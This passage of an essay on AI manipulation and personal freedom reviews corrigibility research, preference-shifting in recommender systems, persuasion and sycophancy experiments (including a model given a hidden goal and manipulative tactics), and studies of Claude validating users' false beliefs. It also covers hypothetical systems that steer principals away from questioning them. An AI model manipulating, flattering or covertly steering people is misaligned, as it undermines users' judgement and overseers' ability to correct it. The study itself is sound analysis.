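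He still thinks corrigibility is the best goal to aim for. He never wanted his equations to be central to an AI system's training, and he trusted people to recognise bad behaviour in a concrete example more than he trusted anyone to write down the right equation. In their research plans in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose both rewarding systems according to a formal measure of corrigibility and training them on large sets of labelled examples.

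In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust never happened, and the system refuses and tries to educate him with accurate history. They label this a failure because the system is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. But if it wrote the pamphlet, it would help him deceive his readers. A system that leaves its principal's choices free can therefore help him take away other people's freedom. Potham and Harms want to certify principals and to set technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal commands.

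One reader of Harms's proposal worried that the examples would combine many people's different ideas of manipulation, and that a system would generalise from them correctly only by luck. Harms's answer is to begin with uncontroversial cases in a few familiar tasks and train the system to be passive everywhere else. But he has become more pessimistic about correcting a system by testing it. Removing every sign of manipulation that testers can see might leave only the kinds they can't see, just as a mechanic can get rid of an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault. According to Robert Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, Harms considers his own agenda "extremely dangerous" and thinks it would be much wiser to slow down AI research.

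### Which of a person's values should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that the same difficulty arises for systems that aim to satisfy people rather than empower them. A reward function scores everything a system might do, and designers usually assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues instead let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can change.

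In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would now score seeing one at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. Suppose the system has ten rounds, doing nothing scores zero, and each round is scored by how Bob feels at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories every round gives −100 + 9 × 100, or 800 points, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work much like this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

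The system could instead use the reward function that Bob has at the start. This works if the system meets him before anybody has converted him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will go on showing him conspiracy theories forever to keep him as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient currently approves of. If the patient approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

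Having the system look less far ahead helps with Bob, since showing him a single conspiracy theory only loses it 100 points. But Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. They compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and conclude that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

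Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system offers Bob trips to the opera. He hates the first evening, which scores −100, and loves all the others, which score 100 each. The numbers are the same, but many people would be glad that he went. Carroll and colleagues make the same point, that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. So a formula that contains only Bob's scores before and after the change can't distinguish good influence from bad. It would also need to include how the system changed his mind, for example whether it told him the truth.

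Another approach, taken in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, is to avoid relying on anyone's actual values, because preferences change and are hard to identify. The paper measures people's ability to bring about whatever they might want, so a system gains nothing by making them easy to please. But like Harms's fixed range of values, this measure also doesn't penalize the system for changing people's values while pursuing something else.

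Or a system could do as its principal says. Harms imagines that on Monday he wants to become someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI system to rearrange his brain. He thinks a corrigible system should follow his instructions and leave his brain alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. This protects him from a system that claims to know his wishes better than he does, but it won't be enough if the system can influence which instructions he gives.

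### What would people conclude with unlimited time?

Byrnes considers a baseline that would allow a system to teach philosophy. The baseline is what an idealised copy of the principal would conclude if she had unlimited time to think in good circumstances. A system would be advising the principal if it moved her towards those conclusions, and manipulating her if it moved her away from them. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that the copy's conclusions are well defined. The copy might go mad if she thought for ever, and different people might never converge on true beliefs. He also has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to care about something so abstract.

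The copy could also inherit the effects of manipulation. If someone copied the woman in the building after the guard had manipulated her, the copy might go on forever finding better reasons to stay. Berlin would also recognise the danger in a system that acts on what a person's wiser self would want. If the system decided that the copy wouldn't press the off switch, it could ignore the principal who was pressing it. Byrnes himself asks whether such a system would be corrigible.

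A comment on his essay tentatively describes a more modest version, proposed by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI. The system considers every action it could take and imagines the person she would eventually become after each one. It takes an action only if these possible future people, taken together, approve. Suppose an advertisement could persuade her to want to fill the world with paperclips. The future person who had seen it would be delighted, but all the others would be appalled, so the system wouldn't show it to her.

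This deals with the case of a perfect brainwasher, whose victim approves of everything he did, because the victim's vote would no longer be the only one. But someone has to decide how much each future person's vote should count. Suppose one powerful experience would make the principal care much more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. How far her values should move then depends on whether we treat that experience as normal or as a strange thing to arrange.

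### Indifference, small effects and human judgement

A system might avoid manipulating people if it didn't care what they ended up wanting. Byrnes rejects this approach because he thinks a system that didn't care whether people understood its discoveries would produce plausible rubbish. One commenter replied that a sincere conspiracy theorist also cares whether people understand him, and can't tell that he is wrong.

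Another commenter proposes that AI systems should care about what people believe only in certain permitted ways. If a system is helping a company decide how its future AI should behave, it could explain the relevant considerations, but it shouldn't choose its words to bring about the decision it prefers. If it thinks the company is making a mistake, it should leave a note saying so. This seems right, since an open objection lets people judge the reasons for themselves. It is also easier to check than a system's attitude to everything people might conclude.

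Limiting how much a system affects the world is less promising. The idea is that changing someone's goals tends to have unusually large effects, so a system that avoided large effects would leave her goals alone. Byrnes objects that good advice can have large effects too. Telling the woman that the building is on fire changes her evening completely, while steering her to the east door by talking about a café hardly changes anything.

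Harms would reply that news of the fire, like news that a shop has closed, changes her plan and not her values. A system could therefore share facts like this freely while avoiding influence on the values behind people's plans. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated his objection to the null policy, because he had been treating every change in what someone is trying to do as a change in what she wants. But he doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The distinction helps least with people who are still working out what they value, since a fact may change their values as well as their plans.

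An AI system could instead rely on human judgement, learning which kinds of influence people consider good or bad and using only the kinds they consider good. It wouldn't need a definition of manipulation. But the gradual change in people's values that worries Byrnes could also change which kinds of influence they consider good. If the system also had the goal of creating a world full of pleasure and nothing else, it might gradually shift people's standards until they approved of its plans, without ever breaking the standards they held at the time.

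One commenter thinks instructions would be enough to prevent manipulation. The person the system works for tells it not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to warn her about borderline cases. If it favors futures with pink ponies, it must tell her that it has been describing those futures in a flattering way, and she can tell it to stop. Another commenter replies that the system might steer her away from asking about manipulation, or arrange for somebody else to ask instead. He expects that he would object to the system's methods now, but might not after talking to it.

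The instruction helps if the system is honest and sincerely wants to follow it. But the principal shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is working, because the system has been talking to her. Someone who hasn't spoken to the system could compare its conversations with standards the principal wrote down beforehand, much as the woman's friends could read the guard's diary.

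## How far do AI systems now shape what people believe and decide?

Byrnes worries about a future AI system that slowly changes people's standards. But researchers have begun to measure how much people change their minds after talking to existing chatbots. In the largest experiments, a single conversation moved political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and most of the change wore off within months.

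A chatbot can change someone's mind without making them less free. To judge whether it has made them less free, we need to know whether it took away an option, gave them a false belief, changed what they value, or made a decision they had handed over to it. The chatbots in these studies didn't take away options themselves, but some users lost options by acting on what a chatbot had told them.

### Talking politics with a chatbot

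In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated a political statement before and after the conversation, and the model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points further towards its position than a control group moved. In the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

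In these experiments, the models were most persuasive when told to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Asking a model to recast the issue in moral terms worked worse than simply asking it to be as persuasive as it could. Many people expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener, but giving the models information about a person's attitudes, background and politics added only 0.4 points on average.

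The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

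A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to either a chatbot or a human. The study's debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

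| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may not have helped, since the change in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

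The AI won mainly by writing more. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser from a company that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and talking with AI increased it by about 21p.

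These effects were much smaller when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to AI about Save the Children four and a half months earlier gave no detectably larger share of a new bonus. So one conversation with a very persuasive AI seems to have little lasting effect. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

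The experiments probably overstate how much chatbots sway people in everyday life, because few people would spend ten minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot unless they were paid to. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend might be more persuasive than either a debater or a chatbot.

A single agreement score can't show whether a person's values changed or only their factual beliefs. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a question about immigration may have learned something about its effects, or may have come to care more about the people it affects.

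### Adding manipulation on purpose

Political persuasion experiments mostly measure whether AI can change people's minds, whatever method it uses. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating manipulation. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

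The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to put more money into a risky fund. With one group of people, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. With another group, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to the model.

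In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two versions. Neither version got significantly more people to donate money than the cards did.

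On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more opinions than the cards or the version without manipulative instructions. The latter was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions about supplements, and neither version got more people to pay for a trial. The supplement results may be due more to the test than to the topic of health, since people found the chatbot repetitive on this topic and the cards looked like reviews from other users.

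Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had made them doubt their surroundings or attacked some group of people. But these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

These results are somewhat reassuring, with two reservations. Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation and then told people that the funds and supplements were made up, so the study can't show how long any effect would last. They also used another AI model to spot the manipulative tactics. That model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones.

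Akbulut and colleagues also argue that manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to reason. That seems right as a claim about how we should treat each other. But if the guard tells the woman that the north door is locked and she doesn't believe him, his attempt wrongs her without making her less free, because she still goes home by the north door.

### Flattery

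A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Developers have long trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Mrinank Sharma and others that language models tend to give answers that users rate highly rather than answers that are true, which researchers call sycophancy.

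In later experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how flattery affects people who ask a chatbot for advice about conflicts with others. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship. Compared with people whose chatbot didn't flatter them, they also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and said they were more likely to use it again.

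The flattering chatbot less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or how they might see it. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks whether he was right to walk out. The chatbot tells him that he was protecting his boundaries, which may be true, but never asks why his sister was upset. He can still ring her, and he may not believe anything false about the quarrel, but he decides whether to ring her after considering only his own side.

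This resembles the guard who keeps talking about the café by the east door, except that the man using the chatbot enjoys the conversation and wants to come back. It is also less clear that anybody is steering him, since the chatbot may have no aim beyond pleasing him. The experiments measured only what people said they would do, so some who felt less like apologising may still have apologised later.

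### Private conversations

To see how often AI shapes people's beliefs and decisions outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give the user a false belief, and for ones in which the user let Claude make moral judgements for them, or let it decide or write something that depended on the user's own values.

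About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of giving the user a false belief, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer still. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

In the risky conversations, Claude was more likely to agree too readily than to make things up, which it seldom did. Some users thought their colleagues or the government were secretly following them, and Claude told them they were right. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict after hearing only one side.

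Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have taken on a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case in which Claude had distorted somebody's value judgements.

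These percentages are small, but if a service had 100 million conversations a day, and its chatbot and users were like Claude and its users, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of false belief. The true rate of harm could also be higher, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. For example, if a woman left her husband on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later, the researchers would find out only if she told Claude in a conversation they sampled.

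But the study had no comparison group. Someone who already suspected his neighbours of spying on him might have become just as certain without Claude, perhaps by talking to people online. The study therefore shows that chatbots sometimes take part in people's delusions, but not how often they cause them. It also covers only Claude, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did much of the work.

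### What users reward

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore be more likely to notice that a user regretted sending a message to an ex-girlfriend than that a user still believes a conspiracy theory.

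Training a chatbot on people's approval does not necessarily make it more likely to take over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train a chatbot. They wrote 360 conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement roughly as often as replies picked at random, so the preference model did not reduce the problem or make it worse. It was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for being told what to do.

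Training a chatbot to change minds can make it more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had a chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available chatbot from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model. It also made the chatbot's claims slightly less accurate. The method added less than a point on average to the effect of the commercial models.

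Among more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New versions of Claude might explain some of the rise, but the people who rate conversations may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a chatbot. The researchers say they can't tell which of these explanations is right.

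### Fair persuasion or manipulation?

The next table groups the main findings by what happened to the person and gives each study's best evidence on whether it happened by fair means.

| Finding | What happened to the person | Evidence about the method |
|---|---|---|
| AI moved political opinions | A belief or a value changed, and some of the new beliefs were false | Researchers checked the claims for accuracy |
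| AI raised more for charity | They made a different decision, but made it themselves | The AI gave facts about what donations achieve |
| Gemini changed opinions in pursuit of a hidden goal | A belief changed, and sometimes a decision about money | Researchers compared the model with and without manipulative instructions |
| Flattery made people less willing to make up | They gave less thought to the other side | The flattering replies left out the other person's view |
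| Claude's users adopted conspiracy theories | They came to believe something false | The beliefs were false, but Claude may not have caused them |
| Claude's users sent messages it had written | They handed over a decision | Some users regretted it and said the message wasn't really theirs |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to check. If a chatbot changes someone's mind with false claims, it has misrepresented her options, as the guard did. But people can also mislead each other with true statements, and in all the persuasion experiments the chatbot argued for one side. Barristers also argue for one side, but a jury knows which side each barrister is on and hears from both.

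In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Telling them might not have mattered much, since they report that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. It would be more useful to tell people what the chatbot is trying to get them to do. In the Google DeepMind study, people knew they were talking to AI but not that it had a goal, whether or not it had been given manipulative instructions. The study therefore measures the effect of the tactics but not of the secrecy. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require another group who knew that the chatbot's goal was to get them to choose the risky fund.

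We could also ask people later whether they are glad to have changed their minds, which would be close to Christman's test for whether a desire is someone's own. The follow-ups asked people for their current views on the issue, but not what they thought of how they had formed them. Most of the effect faded, but that doesn't settle whether people approved of how they were persuaded, since people also forget good arguments. Regret is better evidence when someone expresses it, but most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief still held it, and would presumably have said they were glad to have learned it.

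A better test is whether a method of persuasion works only when the reasons are good. In the 2026 experiments, people changed their minds more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. AI made about 37 claims in a typical conversation. At the median length of 14 minutes, the listener would have had about 23 seconds to consider each one.

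Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work by Thomas Costello and others, who found in one study that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories and in another that it could talk people into them. If similar methods work in both directions, what a person ends up believing depends a good deal on who instructs the AI.

Not all of this is manipulation. The human persuaders also did better when they made more claims, and few people would say a debater takes away our freedom by knowing a lot of statistics. A listener can check the claims afterwards, and she may have learned a good deal that is true. But as more claims arrive at once, she becomes less able to judge them herself and has to rely more on the honesty of whoever sent them.

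### Asking to be told

Many of Claude's users asked it, without being tricked or pressured, to judge their partners and to write messages they could copy word for word. A few asked whether to shower or eat first, and one told Claude to "think instead of me".

This could erode someone's autonomy even if every request is sensible. Suppose a man finds it hard to write to his teenage daughter, so he asks a chatbot to draft a message. The message is good and saves him a miserable hour. Two years later he has sent her two hundred such messages and written none himself. He may no longer know what he would have said. His daughter has come to think he is more patient and articulate than he is, and he now has to keep up that impression.

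Sharma and colleagues describe how such effects can build on each other. Someone who acts on judgements that aren't his own ends up in circumstances that suit those judgements, and he makes his next choices there. He may also lose the people who could have told him something was wrong. Some heavily reliant users dismissed their families and therapists as no help. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people, though some of these users may have turned to Claude because they were already alone.

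There is still little evidence that relying on AI wears people down over time, and a study of single conversations can't show long-term effects. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of longer use, one by Hannah Rose Kirk and others and one by Lennart Luettgau and others. Neither found a lasting benefit to people's well-being, but the lack of a benefit isn't a sign of harm, and well-being is different from autonomy.

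One reply to the worry about erosion is that choosing to rely on advice is itself an exercise of freedom. We let doctors choose our medicines and accountants fill in our tax returns. A woman who hates thinking about electricity tariffs and lets a chatbot pick one has more time for things she cares about. If the chatbot refused and told her to reflect on her own values, it would override the one clear preference she expressed. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't count deferring to someone as disempowering in itself, and they point out that a person with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

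This reply is right about the woman and her electricity. She knows what she has handed over, doesn't much mind how it turns out, and can take the decision back next year. The reply is less convincing about the man and his daughter. He chose each message without ever choosing to become someone who can't write to her. If he tried to stop and found that he couldn't, he would be much like the smoker racing to the tobacconist, who is free on the pure negative view but not in control of his own life.

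Asking for advice also doesn't give the adviser permission to pursue a different goal. A chatbot that picks the electricity supplier that pays its developer a commission is like the librarian who leaves out every book that criticises the mayor's bridge. A user who compares tariffs herself would probably notice a strangely expensive one, but she won't if she has stopped looking. So the more she relies on the chatbot, the more it matters whether it is acting in her interest, and the less able she is to find out.

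That is a reason to make reliance on chatbots easy to check and undo, rather than to stop it. When the man asks what to write to his daughter, the chatbot could first ask what he wants her to know. Answering would take him another minute, and the message would include something of his own. If he says he is tired and just wants a draft, the chatbot should probably write one.

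## Is a person free if someone could manipulate them but does not?

Suppose the guard retires and a kinder one takes over. The new guard has the keys to all four doors, and nobody supervises him, so he could lock the woman in or lie to her about the exits whenever he liked. But he has never done either, and he doesn't intend to. She comes and goes as she pleases, and everything he tells her is true.

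If only interference takes away freedom, a person who could be manipulated but is not seems to be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Berlin accepted this consequence even under a dictatorship, where subjects are free in the negative sense as long as the dictator happens to leave them alone.

Philip Pettit, Quentin Skinner and other philosophers deny that she is free. They call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, and their standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives her an order. She does what she likes, but only because he lets her. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's three-part definition of domination, under which one person dominates another if he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other could make. The new guard meets all three conditions. Pettit says that freedom requires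 open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it".

Republicans don't object to every kind of power. An alcoholic might ask a friend to keep the key to the drinks cupboard, and Pettit doesn't think the friend dominates him. Likewise, if the residents could give the guard instructions and dismiss him for ignoring them, he could lock the doors at night without dominating anybody.

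### Flattering the guard

Pettit's main argument starts from Berlin's view that a slave can't free herself by learning to want only what her master allows. Pettit argues that, for the same reason, she can't free herself by flattering her master until he allows what she wants. Whether she changes her own wishes or his, he keeps the power. Hamilton cites Pettit's example of someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst. If the praise always works, the spouse never interferes, but few of us would call this marriage free.

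The argument is convincing against anyone who counts only actual interference, but the two cases aren't quite alike. Whether the north door opens when the woman pushes it depends on what the guard wants, because he has the key, and not on what she wants. So if she charms him into leaving it open, she changes what would happen if she tried to leave. We can agree with Berlin that she gains nothing by giving up her wish to leave and still think she gains something by winning the guard over.

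Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think negative freedom can explain what is wrong with having to flatter someone who has power over you. Suppose a guard would lock the doors as soon as a woman stopped being nice to him. She can go home or tell him what she thinks of him, but she can't do both. As the encyclopedia puts their point, people who reach their goals only by "bowing and scraping" have fewer combinations of actions open to them than people who reach the same goals unconditionally.

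Carter and Kramer appeal to probability to address the remaining case, the guard who doesn't need flattering. A person's freedom depends partly on how likely other people are to stop her in future, and someone with unchecked power over her is generally more likely to do so than someone without it. Carter calls the total of these risks, across all the combinations of actions she might try, her expected preclusion.

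Suppose the woman has 200 possible plans for next week, and there is a 1% chance that the guard will lock her in and prevent all of them, so her expected preclusion is two plans. Another woman, in a building with no guard, also has 200 plans, but there is a 3% chance that vandals will jam her doors for the week, so her expected preclusion is six plans. By this measure the woman with the guard is freer, but republicans would say that only she is dominated, as long as the police would go after the vandals.

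### Is improbable interference enough?

According to Goldwater, Pettit thinks the connection between slavery and unfreedom is conceptual, not just a matter of how likely a master is to interfere. The encyclopedia gives the example of a husband who believes in equality and would never stand in his wife's way, though his society's norms would let him. On the republican view, she is subject to his power whether or not he wants that power. Other people may also treat her differently because of it, for example when deciding whether to offer her a job.

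The example is powerful, but the point about jobs supports Carter's view as much as Pettit's. An employer who turns her down because her husband might object has actually taken an option away from her, so we can count that loss without saying that the husband's unused power is itself a loss of freedom.

Republicans also have to say how firmly interference must be ruled out for a person to be free. A stranger could stab any of us in the street, and if that possibility makes us unfree to walk there, nobody is free to walk anywhere. Pettit and Skinner therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. But it isn't clear whether attackers act with impunity if the police catch 70% of them, and even if the police caught them all, some people would still get stabbed. More recently, Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have proposed that a person is free if laws and customs make interference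 so remote that she can ignore it. Defenders of negative freedom reply that this sounds much like requiring interference to be very improbable.

Carter also argues that if freedom means the absence of unchecked power, we can't give freedom as a reason for limiting unchecked power, because we would only be repeating ourselves. This seems too quick. Someone can think that living at another person's mercy is bad in itself, call its absence "freedom", and so have a good reason to limit unchecked power.

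The two sides agree about more cases than they seem to. Both can say that the woman would be freer if somebody took away the new guard's keys. They disagree about how much freer she would be, and about whether a guard who is certain never to use his keys makes her less free. Kindness doesn't make this certain, because a kind guard may still fall ill, lose his temper or hand over to someone else. Carter would say that a guard who will certainly never interfere takes no freedom from her, and this seems right about what she is able to do. But she could hardly know that he would never interfere, and until she did, she would have good reason to want a way of stopping him.

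### Power that leaves people free

Even using power over someone doesn't always make her less free. Carter (2007) shows this in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, using the Italian political scientist Mario Stoppino's classification of kinds of power. For Stoppino, one person exercises power over another by getting her to decide to do something that suits him. He exercises power if he points a gun at her and she walks out of the room, but uses violence if he pushes her out, because she doesn't decide to leave.

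Carter argues that power in this sense can make someone less free on the pure negative view, even though a person who gives in to it could always have refused. As in the case of the mugger, he says, it can leave her with fewer combinations of actions. This can happen even if nobody utters a threat, because for Carter her freedom depends on what the person with the power would do if she refused.

The people who would stop someone can also be several steps removed from the person with the power. Suppose a priest could expel a woman from her church, her employer would then sack her, and without wages she couldn't afford the train. If the priest would expel her for disobeying him, he has reduced her freedom to travel, even though the conductor would be the one to put her off the train. But if he threatens her only with hell, Carter says, he takes away none of her freedom, because nobody in this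 world would prevent her from doing anything.

Offers usually add to what people can do, but they may give others more power over them than threats do. Someone offered $10,000 not to park in a certain space is more likely to leave it empty than someone facing a $10 fine for parking there.

Carter treats manipulation case by case. Hiding the code to a safe from someone makes her unfree to open it, because she doesn't know *how*. If the guard tells the woman that an open door is locked, she lacks only the knowledge *that* she can leave, so the lie gives him power over her but does not take away any of her freedom. Brainwashing takes away freedom if it gives someone a phobia that makes an action impossible for her, but advertising and emotional propaganda change only what she is inclined to do.

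(Strictly, Carter doesn't call the hidden code or the phobia an exercise of power at all, since neither leaves her free to do otherwise.)

If Carter is right that most manipulation doesn't make people less free, then the mere ability to carry out such manipulation can't either. The new guard's ability to lock the doors would slightly reduce the woman's freedom, but his ability to lie about them wouldn't. For Pettit, the unused ability to lie also reduces freedom, because his doorkeeper can conceal a door as well as close it.

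Pettit's view seems to handle the lie itself better, as the wallpapered door showed. But it has difficulty with unused power, because nearly everyone can lie to nearly everyone else. The woman's friends could tell her that the north door is locked, and they would probably get away with it. If being able to lie to her were enough for domination, she would be unfree just because she has friends.

The difference must lie in what she can do about it. She can ask a second friend or try the door herself, and she can stop believing a friend who has misled her before. She is much more exposed to the guard if he is the only person who knows which doors are open. So a person who can deceive someone dominates her only to the extent that she can't check what she hears, has no one else to ask, and can't punish the liar. That extent varies, and some people depend on a single adviser for almost everything.

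### Chatbots as authorities

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives this name to computer systems used to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know and have, and what their options will be. Examples include search engines and the software that allocates visas. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users.

Lazar measures such power by its degree (how much difference it can make to a person), its scope (how much of her life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). A chatbot that picks someone's electricity tariff has little scope. If she also consults it about her job, her marriage and her health, its scope is large, even if each piece of advice influences her only slightly.

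Small effects on individuals can also add up. Lazar imagines an evenly divided country in which somebody can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose each side has five million voters. If one in 200 voters on one side switched, 25,000 votes would move and that side would lose by 50,000. Nobody would have controlled any of those voters, but whoever could cause the switch would have a great deal of power over the country.

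Hamilton argues that digital advertising and social media already dominate people in Pettit's sense, because companies can influence users for the companies' benefit and users can do very little in return. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window because adverts for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him.

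This is a fairly weak case for a separate republican idea of freedom. Carter could also describe it as the loss of a combination, because the man can't both shop in the ordinary way and be reasonably sure of surprising his partner. Hamilton's argument is stronger when the man doesn't know about the influence. He can open a private window because he knows how adverts work, but he can't take precautions against a feed that shapes his opinions without his noticing.

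### The system or the company?

When a chatbot steers somebody, it isn't obvious who is steering them. Jongepier and Klenk say that with online manipulation it is hard to say who manipulated us, if the question makes sense at all. They summarise a chapter of their book in which Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that when software manipulates people by maximising the time they spend on a site, we can't trace the manipulation to any one person's intentions, and that it is more like something a crowd does together.

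Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, and that government by algorithm could even reduce domination. A bank clerk might refuse a loan because he is hungry or dislikes the customer's accent, but an algorithm wouldn't. However, they say the algorithm mustn't just transmit its creators' will, so customers need to be able to challenge its decisions, and citizens need equal influence over the people who run it.

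Lazar is more willing to say that a system can hold power itself. His rough test is whether the system can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. If it only follows rules that somebody wrote, that person has the power. If it has learned its behaviour from data, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, the power may belong to the system. He doesn't think a system must be conscious or a moral agent to hold power.

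The company behind a current chatbot seems to have much more power over what the chatbot tends to say to millions of people than over what it says to any one of them. The company decides how to train the system, what hidden instructions to give it and when to replace it. But nobody at the company chooses the particular sentence a user reads, and the company may not have expected it.

Suppose that a company trains a chatbot that never misleads anyone, even when the company tells it to. If its good behaviour were really fixed, it would be odd to say that the chatbot dominated its users, because unlike the kind guard, it could not start behaving differently. But the company could train a different version tomorrow and give it the same name and friendly manner. The users would then be as exposed as the woman is when the kind guard's shift ends, and most of them wouldn't notice the change. A well-behaved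 system can therefore be part of a relationship of domination even if it dominates nobody itself.

Making the system impossible to change would protect people from the company, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because no one could then correct a training mistake that had gone unnoticed.

### Promises by the doorkeepers

On the republican view, then, to judge whether people are free we have to ask what would happen if chatbots behaved badly, even if they behave well now. Capasso's test for online manipulation, whether people can check what someone is doing to their choices and stop it, is of this kind.

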